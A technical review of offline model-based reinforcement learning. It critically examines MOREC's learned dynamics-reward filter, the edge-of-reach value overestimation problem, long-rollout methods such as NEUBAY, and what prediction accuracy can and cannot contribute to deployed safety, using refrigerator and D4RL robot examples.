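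This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says its main advantage is that it avoids reward-model error. A fixed check has no learned mistakes to exploit, although a model may still find wrong answers that pass the check. MOREC-MU lacks this protection against the exploitation of learned mistakes.

Wu and colleagues wanted to correct a mismatch between likelihood and the measures people use to judge predictions. For example, they trained a video model on recordings of a robot arm, in which about a fifth of the tokens that encode each frame are the same as in the frame before, so a model can achieve a good likelihood by copying. When the model predicted several frames, 48.6 per cent of its outputs were repetitive. A few hundred updates with the new reward cut this to 9.9 per cent and reduced the mean squared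 error by 26 per cent. They also improved the main measure of visual similarity much more than a further 150,000 steps of likelihood training had.

A small language model had to predict how each action would change the state of a text game. Its accuracy rose from 33 to 57 per cent with a reward for exact matches, and to 63 per cent with a reward designed for the task. Most of the gain came from recognising actions that change nothing. On actions that do change the state, accuracy rose only from 24 to about 34 per cent.

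One of their tests resembles MOREC's filtering. They drew several video predictions from each model and kept the best, judged against the true frames. A single prediction from the retrained model beat the best of five from the original. With 100 predictions each, the original model caught up and eventually did better. So retraining mostly made good predictions more likely on the first try, including ones the original model could already produce, and it seems to have reduced variety somewhat. A filter with a good score could recover some of the same gain by drawing more candidates than the ten MOREC draws, but this would take more computation.

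The four approaches differ mainly in where their training signal comes from and how far it reaches.

| Approach | Signal | Where the signal exists | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Probability of the recorded next state | Recorded pairs | The model |
| RLVR-World | Closeness to the recorded next state | Recorded pairs | The model |
| MOREC | Learned score | Any pair | The choice among ten candidates |
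| MOREC-MU | Learned score | Any pair | The model |

A verifiable reward is reliable because it uses the recorded answer, so it cannot score unrecorded actions, which are the ones an offline learner most needs to evaluate. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their models generalise better to such actions. The dynamics reward can score these actions, but there is no recorded answer to correct the score.

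## How far the dynamics reward generalises

MOREC helps only if its learned score stays reliable further from the data than the dynamics model does. If both fail in the same places, the filter uses a wrong score to choose among wrong next states. Checking this requires the true next state for actions outside the data. Luo and colleagues therefore ran their tests on a simulated refrigerator and on the benchmark robots, where a simulator can supply that state.

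### What the refrigerator's log leaves out

The refrigerator's full rule is

T′ = T − a + (0.02 + 0.06z)(15 − T),

where z, which the agent does not see, is 0 when the door is shut and 1 when it is open. The log contains 2,000 steps, during which the door periodically opens and closes. The proportional controller that chose the actions used an average power of 0.2T + 0.75.

Putting this average power into the rule gives

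door shut: T′ = 0.78T − 0.45

door open: T′ = 0.72T + 0.45.

The temperature therefore settles near −2.0 °C with the door shut and near 1.6 °C with it open. After ten steps, less than a tenth of the initial distance remains. If the door stays in one position for much longer than ten steps at a time, most logged readings are near −2.0 °C with a power of about 0.34 or near 1.6 °C with a power of about 1.07.

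Holding the target of −1 °C takes a power of 0.32 with the door shut and 1.28 with it open, but at that temperature the controller averages 0.55 in both cases. The log also contains few readings near −1 °C with the door open. When the door opens, the average temperature rises from −2.0 °C to −1.0, −0.3 and then 0.2 °C over three steps, so each opening adds only about one such reading.

Luo and colleagues give the controller's noise as 0.1 but don't specify whether this is a standard deviation or a variance, which affects how often the log includes a power near 1.28 at −1 °C. If it is a standard deviation, 1.28 is more than seven standard deviations above the average, so the log almost certainly doesn't include it. If it is a variance, the controller would choose a power that high about once per 100 visits to −1 °C.

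A policy whose only input is the temperature cannot hold exactly −1 °C in both cases, because that input doesn't show whether the door is open. It can get close by increasing the power steeply as the temperature rises around the target. For example, a power of 0.8 + (T + 1) would settle 0.47 °C below the target with the door shut and 0.44 °C above it with the door open. This rule is five times as steep as the controller's, so a policy that uses it soon leaves the narrow band of recorded actions.

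### Results on the refrigerator

The dynamics model was accurate where the logged data were dense and inaccurate elsewhere. Luo and colleagues mapped its error over all temperatures and powers and found that the score was high where the error was low. This match alone is weak evidence that the score measures accuracy, because the model's errors tend to grow with distance from the data, and a score that simply fell with distance would produce a similar map.

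A better test compares the scores of the true next temperature and the model's prediction, given the same current temperature and power. The published paper reports that the true next temperature scored higher "in almost all of the region". Luo and colleagues were more cautious in their October 2023 preprint, which noted exceptions in areas far from the data. The score therefore generalises beyond the logged data, but it has limits even in a problem with one state variable and one action.

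Filtering reduced the model's average error over the whole map by 44 per cent, from 0.226 to 0.127. A filter that chose at random would not have reduced it, so the score must contain information about which candidate is closer to the truth. With only the last discriminator the error was 0.141, so one discriminator provided most of the gain and averaging added a little more.

Luo and colleagues did not compare the filter with averaging the candidates' predictions, which requires no score. Averaging ten candidates with independent errors would reduce the typical error by about two thirds, but networks trained on the same log share many of their errors, so the real reduction would be smaller. The experiment shows that the score is informative, but not that filtering by it works better than averaging.

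They also ran two policies in the model for 200 steps. Under the recorded controller, the rollouts matched the real refrigerator with or without filtering. Under a different test policy, the filtered rollout still matched the real one, but the unfiltered rollout clearly diverged from it. Small errors build up because temperature differences in the refrigerator fade slowly. With the power fixed, a model that predicts 0.1 °C too warm at every step would eventually settle 5 °C too warm. A model given only the temperature and power could not predict when the door will open, so the close match suggests that the door stayed in one position or that the model had information about whether it was open.

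Finally, they trained policies on the model's rollouts and ran them in the real refrigerator. The return is the negative distance from −1 °C, summed over 200 steps.

| Policy | Return | Average distance from −1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with updates to the model (MOREC-MU) | −74 | 0.37 |
| Trained with filtering | −78 | 0.39 |
| The recorded controller | −270 | 1.35 |
| Trained without filtering | −640 | 3.20 |

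Without filtering, training produced a policy much worse than the controller in the log. With filtering, the policy stayed about as close to the target as the steep rule calculated above would once it had settled. Luo and colleagues don't report how much these returns vary across training runs, so the difference between −74 and −78 may be chance, but the other differences are large.

The result for MOREC-MU is the hardest test of the score on this task, because PPO changes the model to raise the score and could have found false transitions to which the discriminators give too high a score. In the experiment with the fixed test policy, the changes instead moved the region of low error to where that policy acts. The score was therefore good enough there to guide PPO's search as well as to choose among a few candidates.

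However, the refrigerator is an easier case than the robots. With the door shut, the next temperature is 0.98T − a + 0.3, which is linear in temperature T and power a, so the pattern a smooth score must extend is simple. The robots have many more state variables, and their motion changes abruptly when their feet hit the ground.

### Scores and errors on Walker2d

For the main robot test, Luo and colleagues used the medium-replay data for Walker2d. They trained a policy by behavioural cloning, ran it in the dynamics model for 500 rollouts and recorded the score of each transition. They then compared each predicted next state with the one the real simulator produces from the same state and action.

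The correlation between score and error was −0.761, so a linear fit would account for about 58 per cent of the variation. As on the refrigerator, part of this could reflect unfamiliar states that both lower the score and raise the error. To check this, the researchers also scored the true next states. Most scored highly even when the model's prediction from the same state and action scored poorly. The discriminators were therefore responding to the next state, not only to how familiar the state and action were.

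This test provides the best evidence from the robots that the score can detect a false transition, but it covers a limited kind of departure from the data. A cloned policy copies the recorded actions, so its rollouts reach unfamiliar states mainly because of the model's errors. A policy trained for a higher return also selects unfamiliar actions, and the test includes few of those.

Luo and colleagues argue that transitions with errors as large as 3.0 must be out of distribution, since the model's root mean square error on held-out data was only 0.63. A large error suggests that a transition is outside the training distribution, but it doesn't measure how far outside. It is also unclear how large these errors are, because Luo and colleagues call the quantity a mean absolute error, but their printed formula sums the absolute differences over all coordinates of the state. Walker2d has 17 coordinates,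 so a sum of 3.0 would be only about 0.18 per coordinate, which is not extreme compared with 0.63.

Luo and colleagues do not report how well ensemble disagreement predicts the error on the same rollouts, so the correlation cannot show that the dynamics reward predicts it better.

### Errors too small to detect

On Walker2d, the scores of true and predicted next states began to differ noticeably only when the error approached 0.3. At smaller errors, the score is little help in choosing the best candidate.

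This is probably partly because the discriminators trained on the adversary's mistakes, which were cruder. The table compares the adversary's root mean square errors on Walker2d with those of the supervised models.

| Data set | Adversarial model | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.72 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Medium-replay | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| Medium-expert | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Average | 1.34 | 0.53 |

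The random data account for much of the difference in the averages. On the medium data, the adversary was only about 15 per cent worse than the supervised model, so its discriminators trained against mistakes about as large as those they later scored. On the random and medium-replay data, the adversary's mistakes were two to five times as large.

Training the dynamics reward on large mistakes is less of a drawback far from the data, where the ensemble's own mistakes can be large. Even if the reward cannot rank two good predictions, it can still reject a very bad one. It could therefore remain useful further from the data than the dynamics model, but only for rejecting very bad predictions, which is a narrower task than predicting the next state.

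### How filtering changes the errors in rollouts

Luo and colleagues tested the score under a new policy on HalfCheetah by running the policy learned by MOREC-MOPO in the dynamics model for 100 rollouts, with and without filtering. The error stayed fairly small throughout the rollouts with filtering, but grew by several orders of magnitude without it. The policy was trained on filtered rollouts, so it may tend to visit regions where filtering works, but the test does more than replay the recorded actions.

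They also measured the worst errors that entered training. They took the largest transition error in each rollout, then averaged these maxima over all the rollouts generated during training.

| Data set | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 3.14 | 212,908 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 3.28 | 304,736 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 3.86 | 11.65 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 6.07 | 249,906 |
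| Hopper random | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Hopper medium | 0.529 | 0.581 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.598 | 0.613 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.556 | 1.553 |
| Walker2d random | 6.96 | 12.64 |
| Walker2d medium | 3.89 | 4.53 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 5.62 | 8.57 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.41 | 8.45 |

Filtering lowered the maximum on every data set, but by very different amounts. On three of the HalfCheetah sets, it prevented a complete breakdown. On Walker2d, it lowered the maximum by between 14 and 60 per cent. On Hopper, it made a large difference only on the medium-expert data, and the difference on the random data was smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

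HalfCheetah's errors grow so large because its task has no terminal state, so an unfiltered rollout continues to the full horizon however absurd its states become. Hopper and Walker2d runs end when the robot falls. An error of 300,000 involves values that no real robot could produce, and a rule that stopped the rollout when any coordinate left the recorded range would probably catch it too. Using the score to prevent such errors is useful, but much easier than using it to choose the most accurate of ten plausible states.

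The unfiltered version also kept MOREC's horizon of 100 steps, so the comparison measures how much filtering helps in long rollouts. It doesn't show how much more accurate MOREC's rollouts are than ordinary short ones, which have fewer steps in which to accumulate error.

Luo and colleagues switched off the choice among candidates and the cut-off together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. The cut-off alone might account for nearly all of the improvement on HalfCheetah. Testing one random candidate with the usual cut-off, and ten candidates with no cut-off, would separate the two effects.

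Even with filtering, the average maximum error on HalfCheetah and Walker2d was between 3 and 7. Some of these errors may come from transitions that the filter rejected. Luo and colleagues explain in the preprint that when a transition's score is too low, the code marks it as terminal but still returns its next state. The remaining large errors come from transitions that scored high enough to pass.

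### Where the score prefers false transitions

The clearest evidence against the claim comes from HalfCheetah. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison of true and predicted next states on all twelve D4RL data sets, again with cloned policies and unfiltered rollouts. The true next state usually received a higher dynamics reward on Hopper and Walker2d, but on some HalfCheetah data sets the model's incorrect prediction sometimes did.

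They attribute this to the limited range over which the score generalises, and estimate that on HalfCheetah the score is reliable only while the error stays below about 1.0. The model's root mean square error on held-out HalfCheetah data was between 0.34 and 0.72. If the two measures are comparable, the score stops being reliable once the error reaches about 1.4 to 2.9 times its held-out value.

They reply that MOREC still works on HalfCheetah because the score of a predicted transition falls as its error grows. Even where a false prediction scores higher than the true transition, the score eventually drops below the threshold, and MOREC ends the rollout before the error becomes very large. The random data cover too narrow a range to show this decline.

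This reply holds only in part, as some invented scores show. Suppose the true next state scores 0.62, a prediction with an error of 1.5 scores 0.68, and one with an error of 4 scores 0.50. If the program selects the third, its score is below the threshold of 0.6 and the rollout correctly stops. But if the first two are both among the candidates, a filter that takes the highest score chooses the wrong prediction, and the rollout continues from a wrong state even though the correct one was available.

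The reply therefore supports the cut-off but not the choice among candidates, which works only if the true next state scores higher than the false ones. The table of maximum errors is evidence for the cut-off, since HalfCheetah's errors stayed below about 6 on average instead of reaching the hundreds of thousands. But beyond the reliable range, a low score may mean only that the situation is unfamiliar. Stopping there is cautious, much like using MOReL's HALT state, but it would also end rollouts whose predictions were correct.

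The results on Walker2d and Hopper still stand, but this failure means that how far the score generalises depends on the robot and the data. A user therefore can't infer its range on a new task from its range on an old one. The two-environments argument showed that a log need not determine the correct score, and measurements on HalfCheetah showed that the learned score was wrong there. The preprint also acknowledges that MOREC's performance depends largely on the accuracy of the learned reward.

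### Setting the threshold without a simulator

Luo and colleagues needed the true next states to find the reliable range on HalfCheetah. They also needed them to set their threshold of 0.6, which they chose from the Walker2d plot because every error at scores of 0.6 or below exceeded 1.0. They note that 1.0 is larger than the model's held-out error on any of the 21 data sets, so an error of that size is a reasonable sign that the model's prediction is unreliable.

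Nobody could draw this plot from a factory log alone, because the log does not show what would have happened next. The true next states were not used to train the score or the policy, but they helped determine which rollouts the policy would train on.

The researchers chose the threshold on one data set and used it unchanged on the other twenty, much as Fu and colleagues recommend tuning on separate tasks. They report that a threshold of 0.6 worked on most tasks. This is some evidence that a threshold can transfer between similar robots. It is much weaker evidence that one would work in a factory or a hospital, where the user may have no related simulator on which to calibrate it.

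The same score can also mean different things on different data sets, because each has its own discriminators, trained against its own adversary. Even perfect predictions would score only 0.693 if the adversary succeeded completely, but recorded transitions could score much higher if it did badly. A threshold of 0.6 might therefore be strict on one data set and lenient on another.

Held-out error on Hopper was between 0.03 and 0.09, so an error of 1.0 is at least eleven times the usual size. A cut-off designed to catch errors above 1.0 would therefore miss many that are serious for Hopper. The cut-off may correspond to a smaller error on Hopper's own discriminators, but the paper doesn't report a calibration for them.

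One could instead set the threshold from held-out recorded transitions, for example at the score that 99 per cent of them exceed. This needs no simulator and adjusts to each set of discriminators. It would control how often the filter rejects real transitions near the data, but not how often it accepts false ones further away, because the log lacks the true next states for actions that a new policy would try there.

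## Whether more accurate rollouts make better policies

If the dynamics reward worked perfectly, every imagined step would match the real environment. According to the last premise of the case for MOREC, policies trained on such rollouts should be better. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, and on most data sets the policies became much worse.

### Training with a perfect model

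The rest of the standard loop stayed the same, including its short rollouts, except that the uncertainty penalties disappeared. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE measure uncertainty differently, but all three penalties are 0 when the model is exact and the environment has no randomness. The methods then reduce to the same procedure, so one set of runs represents all three.

The table gives average normalised scores over six training runs.

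| Data set | Learned model with MOBILE's penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
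| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 |

Five of the nine scores fell below 20. HalfCheetah did much better, although its medium and medium-replay entries for the true dynamics have the same mean and spread, which may be a copying error.

The experiment shows that an accurate model is not enough to make the short-rollout loop work. It doesn't show that accuracy does harm, because making the model exact also removes the penalty. The result is also not a case of objective mismatch, since a perfect model ranks every policy correctly.

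Sims and colleagues conclude that all existing penalty-based methods fail under the true dynamics. That is too broad for MOReL, because they tested its penalty with short rollouts, while the original method used rollouts of up to 500 steps, according to Ni and colleagues.

### Values that no update corrects

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the last step of each rollout. A Bellman update changes the critic's estimate at a state only if the training data contain a step from that state, and a rollout takes no step from its final state. If no rollout can reach that state earlier, the critic's estimate there is used to update other estimates but is never updated itself.

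They call such a state edge-of-reach. Take a deterministic model, rollouts of k steps and a set of starting states, which here are the recorded ones. Let ρₜ(s; π) be the probability that a rollout under policy π is in state s after t steps. Then s is edge-of-reach if

ρₖ(s; π) > 0 for some policy π, and ρₜ(s; π) = 0 for every policy π and every t < k.

A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in k steps but no policy can reach it in fewer. The printed definition checks only steps 1 to k − 1, but step 0 must also count. Otherwise, every recorded state reached by a one-step rollout would be edge-of-reach, even though recorded states do get updates. For a stochastic model, the definition uses a very small probability instead of zero.

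In this example, there are four states in a row: A, B, C and D. At each step the agent either stays put or moves one place to the right. It earns 1 for every step that starts in A, B or C. In D it earns nothing and can never leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying out of D forever is worth 100.

The log contains only A and B, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout from B can reach C after one step and D after two, while a rollout from A gets no further than C. D is edge-of-reach because rollouts can reach it only on their last step, whereas C is not, because a rollout from B can reach it with one step left.

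Suppose the untrained critic happens to value D at 200, when the true value is 0. The rollout B → C → D then produces this update for moving right from C:

Q(C, right) ← 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199.

The correct value is 1. Staying in C is worth 100, so the policy switches to moving right. The next updates set the estimated value of moving right to about 198 at B and 197 at A. The policy now moves toward D from every state, and its actual return from A is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97.

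Every transition in this example is accurate, but the critic's estimates are wrong because the data contain no step taken from D. A three-step rollout, B → C → D → D, would include one, with a reward of 0. The first update on that step would lower the estimate for D from 200 to 198, and further updates would move it towards 0.

If the critic were a table, the overestimation would stop at around 200. But a neural network shares weights between states, so raising the estimate for C tends to raise the estimate for D too. Suppose the shared weights keep D's estimate 5 per cent above C's. Each update then sets C's estimate to 1 plus 0.99 × 1.05 times its old value, so the estimate grows by about 4 per cent a round without limit.

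### Evidence from rewards and corrected values

Exploding estimates could also come from model exploitation, in which the policy finds places where the learned model predicts enormous rewards. Sims and colleagues checked this for the plain loop with a learned model. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the critic's estimates passed 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The average reward in the model was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, and even a reward of 5 at every step is worth only 500 in total. The model's average reward was also close to the true one on HalfCheetah's medium data (4.89 against 5.01) and Hopper's medium-replay data (2.37 against 2.44).

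This rules out inflated rewards as the cause, but model errors may still contribute. A wrong prediction can lead a rollout into a false state that no update has trained, without affecting the reward along the way.

A small experiment by Sims and colleagues gives stronger evidence. An agent moves around a plane, and rollouts use the exact dynamics and start inside a central square. Full episodes last 30 steps, but they cut the rollouts to ten. Performance rose for about 25 rounds of training and later collapsed, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When they repeated the training with the correct values filled in only at edge-of-reach states, the policy learned the task, although the correction applied to just 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

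### Pessimism about values

Nobody has the correct values to fill in for a real task. Sims and colleagues instead propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which drops the uncertainty penalty on the model and trains several critics, usually ten. Each critic n learns from the lowest estimate of the next state:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ × min over i of Qⁱ(s′, π(s′)).

The critics' estimates tend to be similar for states they have been trained on and to differ for edge-of-reach states. An additional term in the training objective keeps the critics diverse. If their estimates for D range from −40 to 200, the target for moving right from C uses the lowest, which gives 1 + 0.99 × (−40), or about −39, and the policy stays in C. It would stay there even if D were excellent, so RAVL is still pessimistic, but its pessimism depends on the critics' disagreement instead of the model's.

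Under the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine data sets in the table, and the penalty-based methods averaged 38.5. However, Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's diversity setting for this test, while the other methods had no penalty left to tune.

With a learned model, the advantage disappears. Over all twelve D4RL data sets, RAVL averages 77.3 and MOBILE 80.0. EDAC, a model-free method that treats its critics the same way, averages 76.0, so the learned model adds little overall. It adds about 13 points on each of HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay sets but lowers the score on several others.

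Sims and colleagues take RAVL's success as a sign that earlier penalties worked by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states are likely to lie. On three data sets, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics. The two measures do overlap, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so the penalties evidently depend on other things too.

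Model error may also matter more outside these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues describe the models for these benchmarks as highly accurate, and they kept an uncertainty penalty on tasks with camera images because it improved their results.

### What a perfect filter would leave unsolved

If MOREC's filter were perfect, its imagined transitions would all follow the true dynamics. With short rollouts and no penalty, training would then be equivalent to the true-dynamics experiment, and the policies would probably fail on Hopper and Walker2d. The dynamics reward could not prevent this failure. In the four-state example, the error is in the critic. All the transitions are true, so a correct dynamics reward gives them the highest score and the filter removes none of them.

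MOREC has some protection against the edge-of-reach problem, though. Luo and colleagues use rollouts of up to 100 steps, and at that length a state is edge-of-reach only if no recorded state leads to it in fewer than 100 steps. They also keep an uncertainty penalty, which would remain even if the filter were perfect.

The cut-off may also help, because MOREC's code marks low-scoring transitions as terminal. If the critic treats terminal transitions in the usual way, its target for them is the reward alone, which would lower the target in the four-state example from 199 to 1. On tasks with mostly positive rewards, this is another form of pessimism.

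These protections come from longer rollouts and from pessimism. A high score for MOREC is therefore not enough to confirm that more accurate transitions improved the policy.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues give the most direct evidence on the effect of rollout horizon. Their method, NEUBAY, extends the Bayesian approach from the bandit example to robots. It has no uncertainty penalty, and they argue that long rollouts control overestimated values instead.

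The argument starts from the ordinary Bellman target, r₁ + γQ(s₁). Replacing Q(s₁) with its own target gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Q(s₂). After H replacements, the value of the first state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ Q(s_H).

The value estimate for a rollout's first state sums discounted rewards from the model, and only the last term, the discounted value of the final state, relies on the critic. That term's weight shrinks as the rollout gets longer. With γ at 0.99, a critic that overestimates the final state by 1,000 adds about 951 to the first state's estimate in a 5-step rollout, 366 in a 100-step rollout and 6 in a 512-step rollout.

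An accompanying bound adds the errors of the updates themselves. If each update leaves an error of at most δ and the final estimate is wrong by ε, the error at the first state is at most

δ(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) + γᴴε.

Lengthening the rollout shrinks the second term but lets the first grow towards 100δ. The bound compares the critic with the policy's value inside the model, so it does not account for errors in the model. Compounding model error is another drawback of long rollouts.

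The weight γᴴ also applies only to the first state in a rollout. States near the end still depend heavily on the final estimate. Averaged over all starting points in a rollout, the weight is 0.97 for 5 steps and 0.63 for 100, so MOREC's longer horizon reduces the dependence on the final estimate but does not remove it.

Ni and colleagues train an ensemble of 100 networks with layer normalisation to keep long rollouts usable. Layer normalisation rescales each network's internal features, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. They tested models on recorded action sequences in 18 combinations of training and test data. The worst errors exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations without layer normalisation and in none with it.

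NEUBAY also stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold set from the logged data. At ζ = 1, the threshold is the largest disagreement on any recorded state-action pair. At ζ = 0.9, a tenth of the recorded pairs exceed it. If each imagined step had the same one-in-ten chance of exceeding it, rollouts would average ten steps. The actual lengths at this setting were roughly 1 to 10 steps, similar to the fixed horizons of earlier methods. At ζ = 1, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps on nearly all the tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

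The table shows how the stopping rule affected the average score. The last three rows use fixed horizons, and their averages come from the scores for individual data sets.

| When a rollout stops | D4RL, 12 data sets | NeoRL, 9 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 1 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| ζ = 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 |
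| After 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 |

At ζ = 0.9, policies scored below 5 on 11 of these 21 data sets, all for Hopper or Walker2d. HalfCheetah was least affected, as it had been with the true dynamics. In the failed runs, the critic's estimates were far above the policies' actual returns, as the argument about the final term predicts.

These differences probably overstate the effect somewhat, because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set using scores from the real simulator, then kept the settings chosen for long rollouts when they tested shorter ones. However, they checked that the result doesn't depend on their choice of critic algorithm. With plain soft actor-critic on D4RL, the average was still 70.3 at ζ = 1 and 23.6 at ζ = 0.9.

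Pessimism can still help when rollouts are long. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its D4RL average, but a somewhat larger penalty raised its score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY's averages are close to MOBILE's published 80.0 on D4RL and 60.7 on NeoRL, and below VIPO's 83.6 and 73.3.

### Separating horizon from accuracy

MOREC adds a filter to MOPO and MOBILE and also lengthens their rollouts, so comparing it with the original methods doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Luo and colleagues kept the 100-step horizon in their unfiltered runs, so those runs don't show what the extra length contributes.

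NEUBAY's results suggest that the longer horizon could account for a large share of any improvement over the original methods. However, NEUBAY's 50-point differences come from training without a penalty. MOPO and MOBILE already have one, which probably prevents much of the overestimation that longer rollouts would otherwise reduce. Ni and colleagues also point to ADM-v2, which runs its model for whole episodes. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

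RAVL gives a rough idea of how much accuracy helps by itself. It uses rollouts of 1 or 5 steps, and replacing its learned model with the true dynamics raised its average score only from 93.8 to 96.0. Results varied by data set, with Walker2d medium rising from 86.3 to 101.2 and Walker2d medium-expert falling from 115.5 to 103.5. If a perfect model adds about two points to short rollouts on D4RL, a filter that only improves the model is unlikely to add much more. NeoRL's narrower data may leave more room for improvement, and RAVL's conservatism may keep its policies from fully exploiting a better model.

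Accuracy matters more as rollouts get longer. On Walker2d's medium data, NEUBAY scored 106.4 when it stopped rollouts at uncertain states and 60.2 when it ran them for a fixed 256 steps. MOREC's filter may likewise help mainly by making 100-step rollouts usable, in which case any improvement in the policy would require both accuracy and a long horizon.

An experiment with six versions of MOREC could separate these explanations. Each version would train a policy on rollouts of at most 5 or 100 steps, with next states taken from the unfiltered ensemble, the filtered ensemble or the true simulator. All six would use the same penalty, calculated from the same ensemble, and treat the end of a rollout the same way.

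The true simulator has no prediction error to accumulate, so the difference between its results at 5 and 100 steps would measure the effect of horizon. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions at 5 steps would measure the effect of accuracy in short rollouts. If filtering helped much more at 100 steps than at 5, its main benefit would be making long rollouts possible. Repeating the six runs without the penalty, and comparing the critic's estimates with real returns each time, would show how much of the protection against edge-of-reach states comes from pessimism.

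## What reward consistency can and cannot do for safety

"Safe" has at least four meanings in offline reinforcement learning. It can mean that training involves no risky trials, that the finished policy does nothing disastrous when deployed, that the policy respects stated limits, such as a maximum power for a compressor, or that the method recognises when a prediction should not be trusted. A controller that spoils no milk during training, because it learns from a log, could still burn out the compressor on its first day of use.

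The dynamics reward is most directly useful for judging whether to trust a model's predictions, since it scores how realistic a predicted transition looks. It affects deployed behaviour only indirectly, through a policy trained on the filtered rollouts, and it contains no safety constraints. Training avoids risky trials because it uses logged data, as in every offline method. MOREC's users would lose this benefit if they tuned the uncertainty penalty by running candidate policies on the real system.

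### Recognising an unreliable prediction

A score for whole transitions can detect errors that a familiarity test would miss. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a familiarity test built from diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from data. Its method, DOSER, adds noise to an action and uses the network to restore it. The network should restore familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so DOSER marks an action with a large restoration error as out of distribution. It tests states the same way with a second network. The thresholds are percentiles of the errors on recorded data, so setting them requires no simulator.

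DOSER penalises some unfamiliar actions and rewards others. It predicts the next state with a dynamics model and gives the action a bonus if that state is familiar and worth at least as much as the state the best familiar action would lead to. Suppose the refrigerator is at 3 °C with the door shut, and the model predicts that a power of 0.3 will cool it to 1.6 °C when the temperature would really stay near 2.9 °C. The action could earn a bonus from this error, because 1.6 °C is common in the log and closer to the target. A dynamics reward could reject the prediction if its score generalises that far.

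### From accuracy to safety

Luo and colleagues measured prediction error and return, not safety. The claim that MOREC makes policies safer is therefore an inference, with four premises:

1. Filtering leaves fewer false transitions in the rollouts.
2. With fewer false transitions, the policy has fewer errors to exploit.
3. A policy that exploits fewer errors behaves on deployment more as it did in the model.
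4. Its behaviour in the model was safe.

The error measurements support the first premise, at least for long rollouts. The refrigerator results offer some support for the next two, because the policy was much worse than the recorded controller without filtering and much better with it.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Suppose the compressor overheats at any power above 1.2. Holding −1 °C with the door open takes 1.28, so a policy rewarded only for temperature would overheat the compressor even if it had trained in a perfect model. Better predictions make the policy's behaviour easier to predict, but someone still has to specify which behaviour is harmful.

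### Hazards missing from the log

Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. A log of ordinary driving contains no such event, so a dynamics model or discriminator trained on that log would have no examples of the hazard.

Filtering could even remove a correct prediction of a hazard. If one network in the ensemble happened to predict the hazard, the discriminators might score that prediction below the ordinary ones because it would look unlike anything in the log. The policy would then train as though the hazard could not happen.

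The filter can also reject a rare hazard that does appear in the log. Suppose a state and action lead to a failure in 1 per cent of recorded cases, while the adversary generates failures 5 per cent of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, for the failure and 0.51 for the normal outcome. Their dynamics rewards are 0.18 and 0.71, so the failure falls far below MOREC's threshold of 0.6 although it is real. Even if the ensemble predicts failures at the right frequency, the filter will nearly always choose a normal outcome. This problem applies to hazards that occur at random, which the benchmark robots' deterministic physics does not include.

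MOREC's other protections offer little help against an unrecorded hazard in a state that looks familiar. MOREC cuts off imagined rollouts at low-scoring transitions, so the policy gets no credit for successes beyond them, and it penalizes uncertainty to discourage unfamiliar actions. Both measures can help when the policy would have to leave the recorded region to meet the hazard.

Stopping rollouts early can also backfire when rewards are negative, as they are for the refrigerator. If a rollout ends with a reward of −4 and the critic counts nothing afterwards, the total is −4, while a rollout that continues usually loses more. Training could then push the policy toward transitions with low dynamics rewards, because those end the rollout. MOReL avoids this by giving its HALT state the worst possible reward at every step, and a safety-critical version of MOREC would need a similar rule.

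### Errors that pass the filter

The discriminators are learned approximations, so a policy can exploit the false transitions that they accept. Removing most errors does not necessarily remove most of the danger. In the earlier calculation with random errors, a filter that removed 99 per cent of 1,000 worthless actions at random would cut the overestimate only by about half, from 3.24 to 1.54. A filter that caught the largest errors first would do better, but one that consistently missed a particular kind of large error might barely reduce the overestimate.

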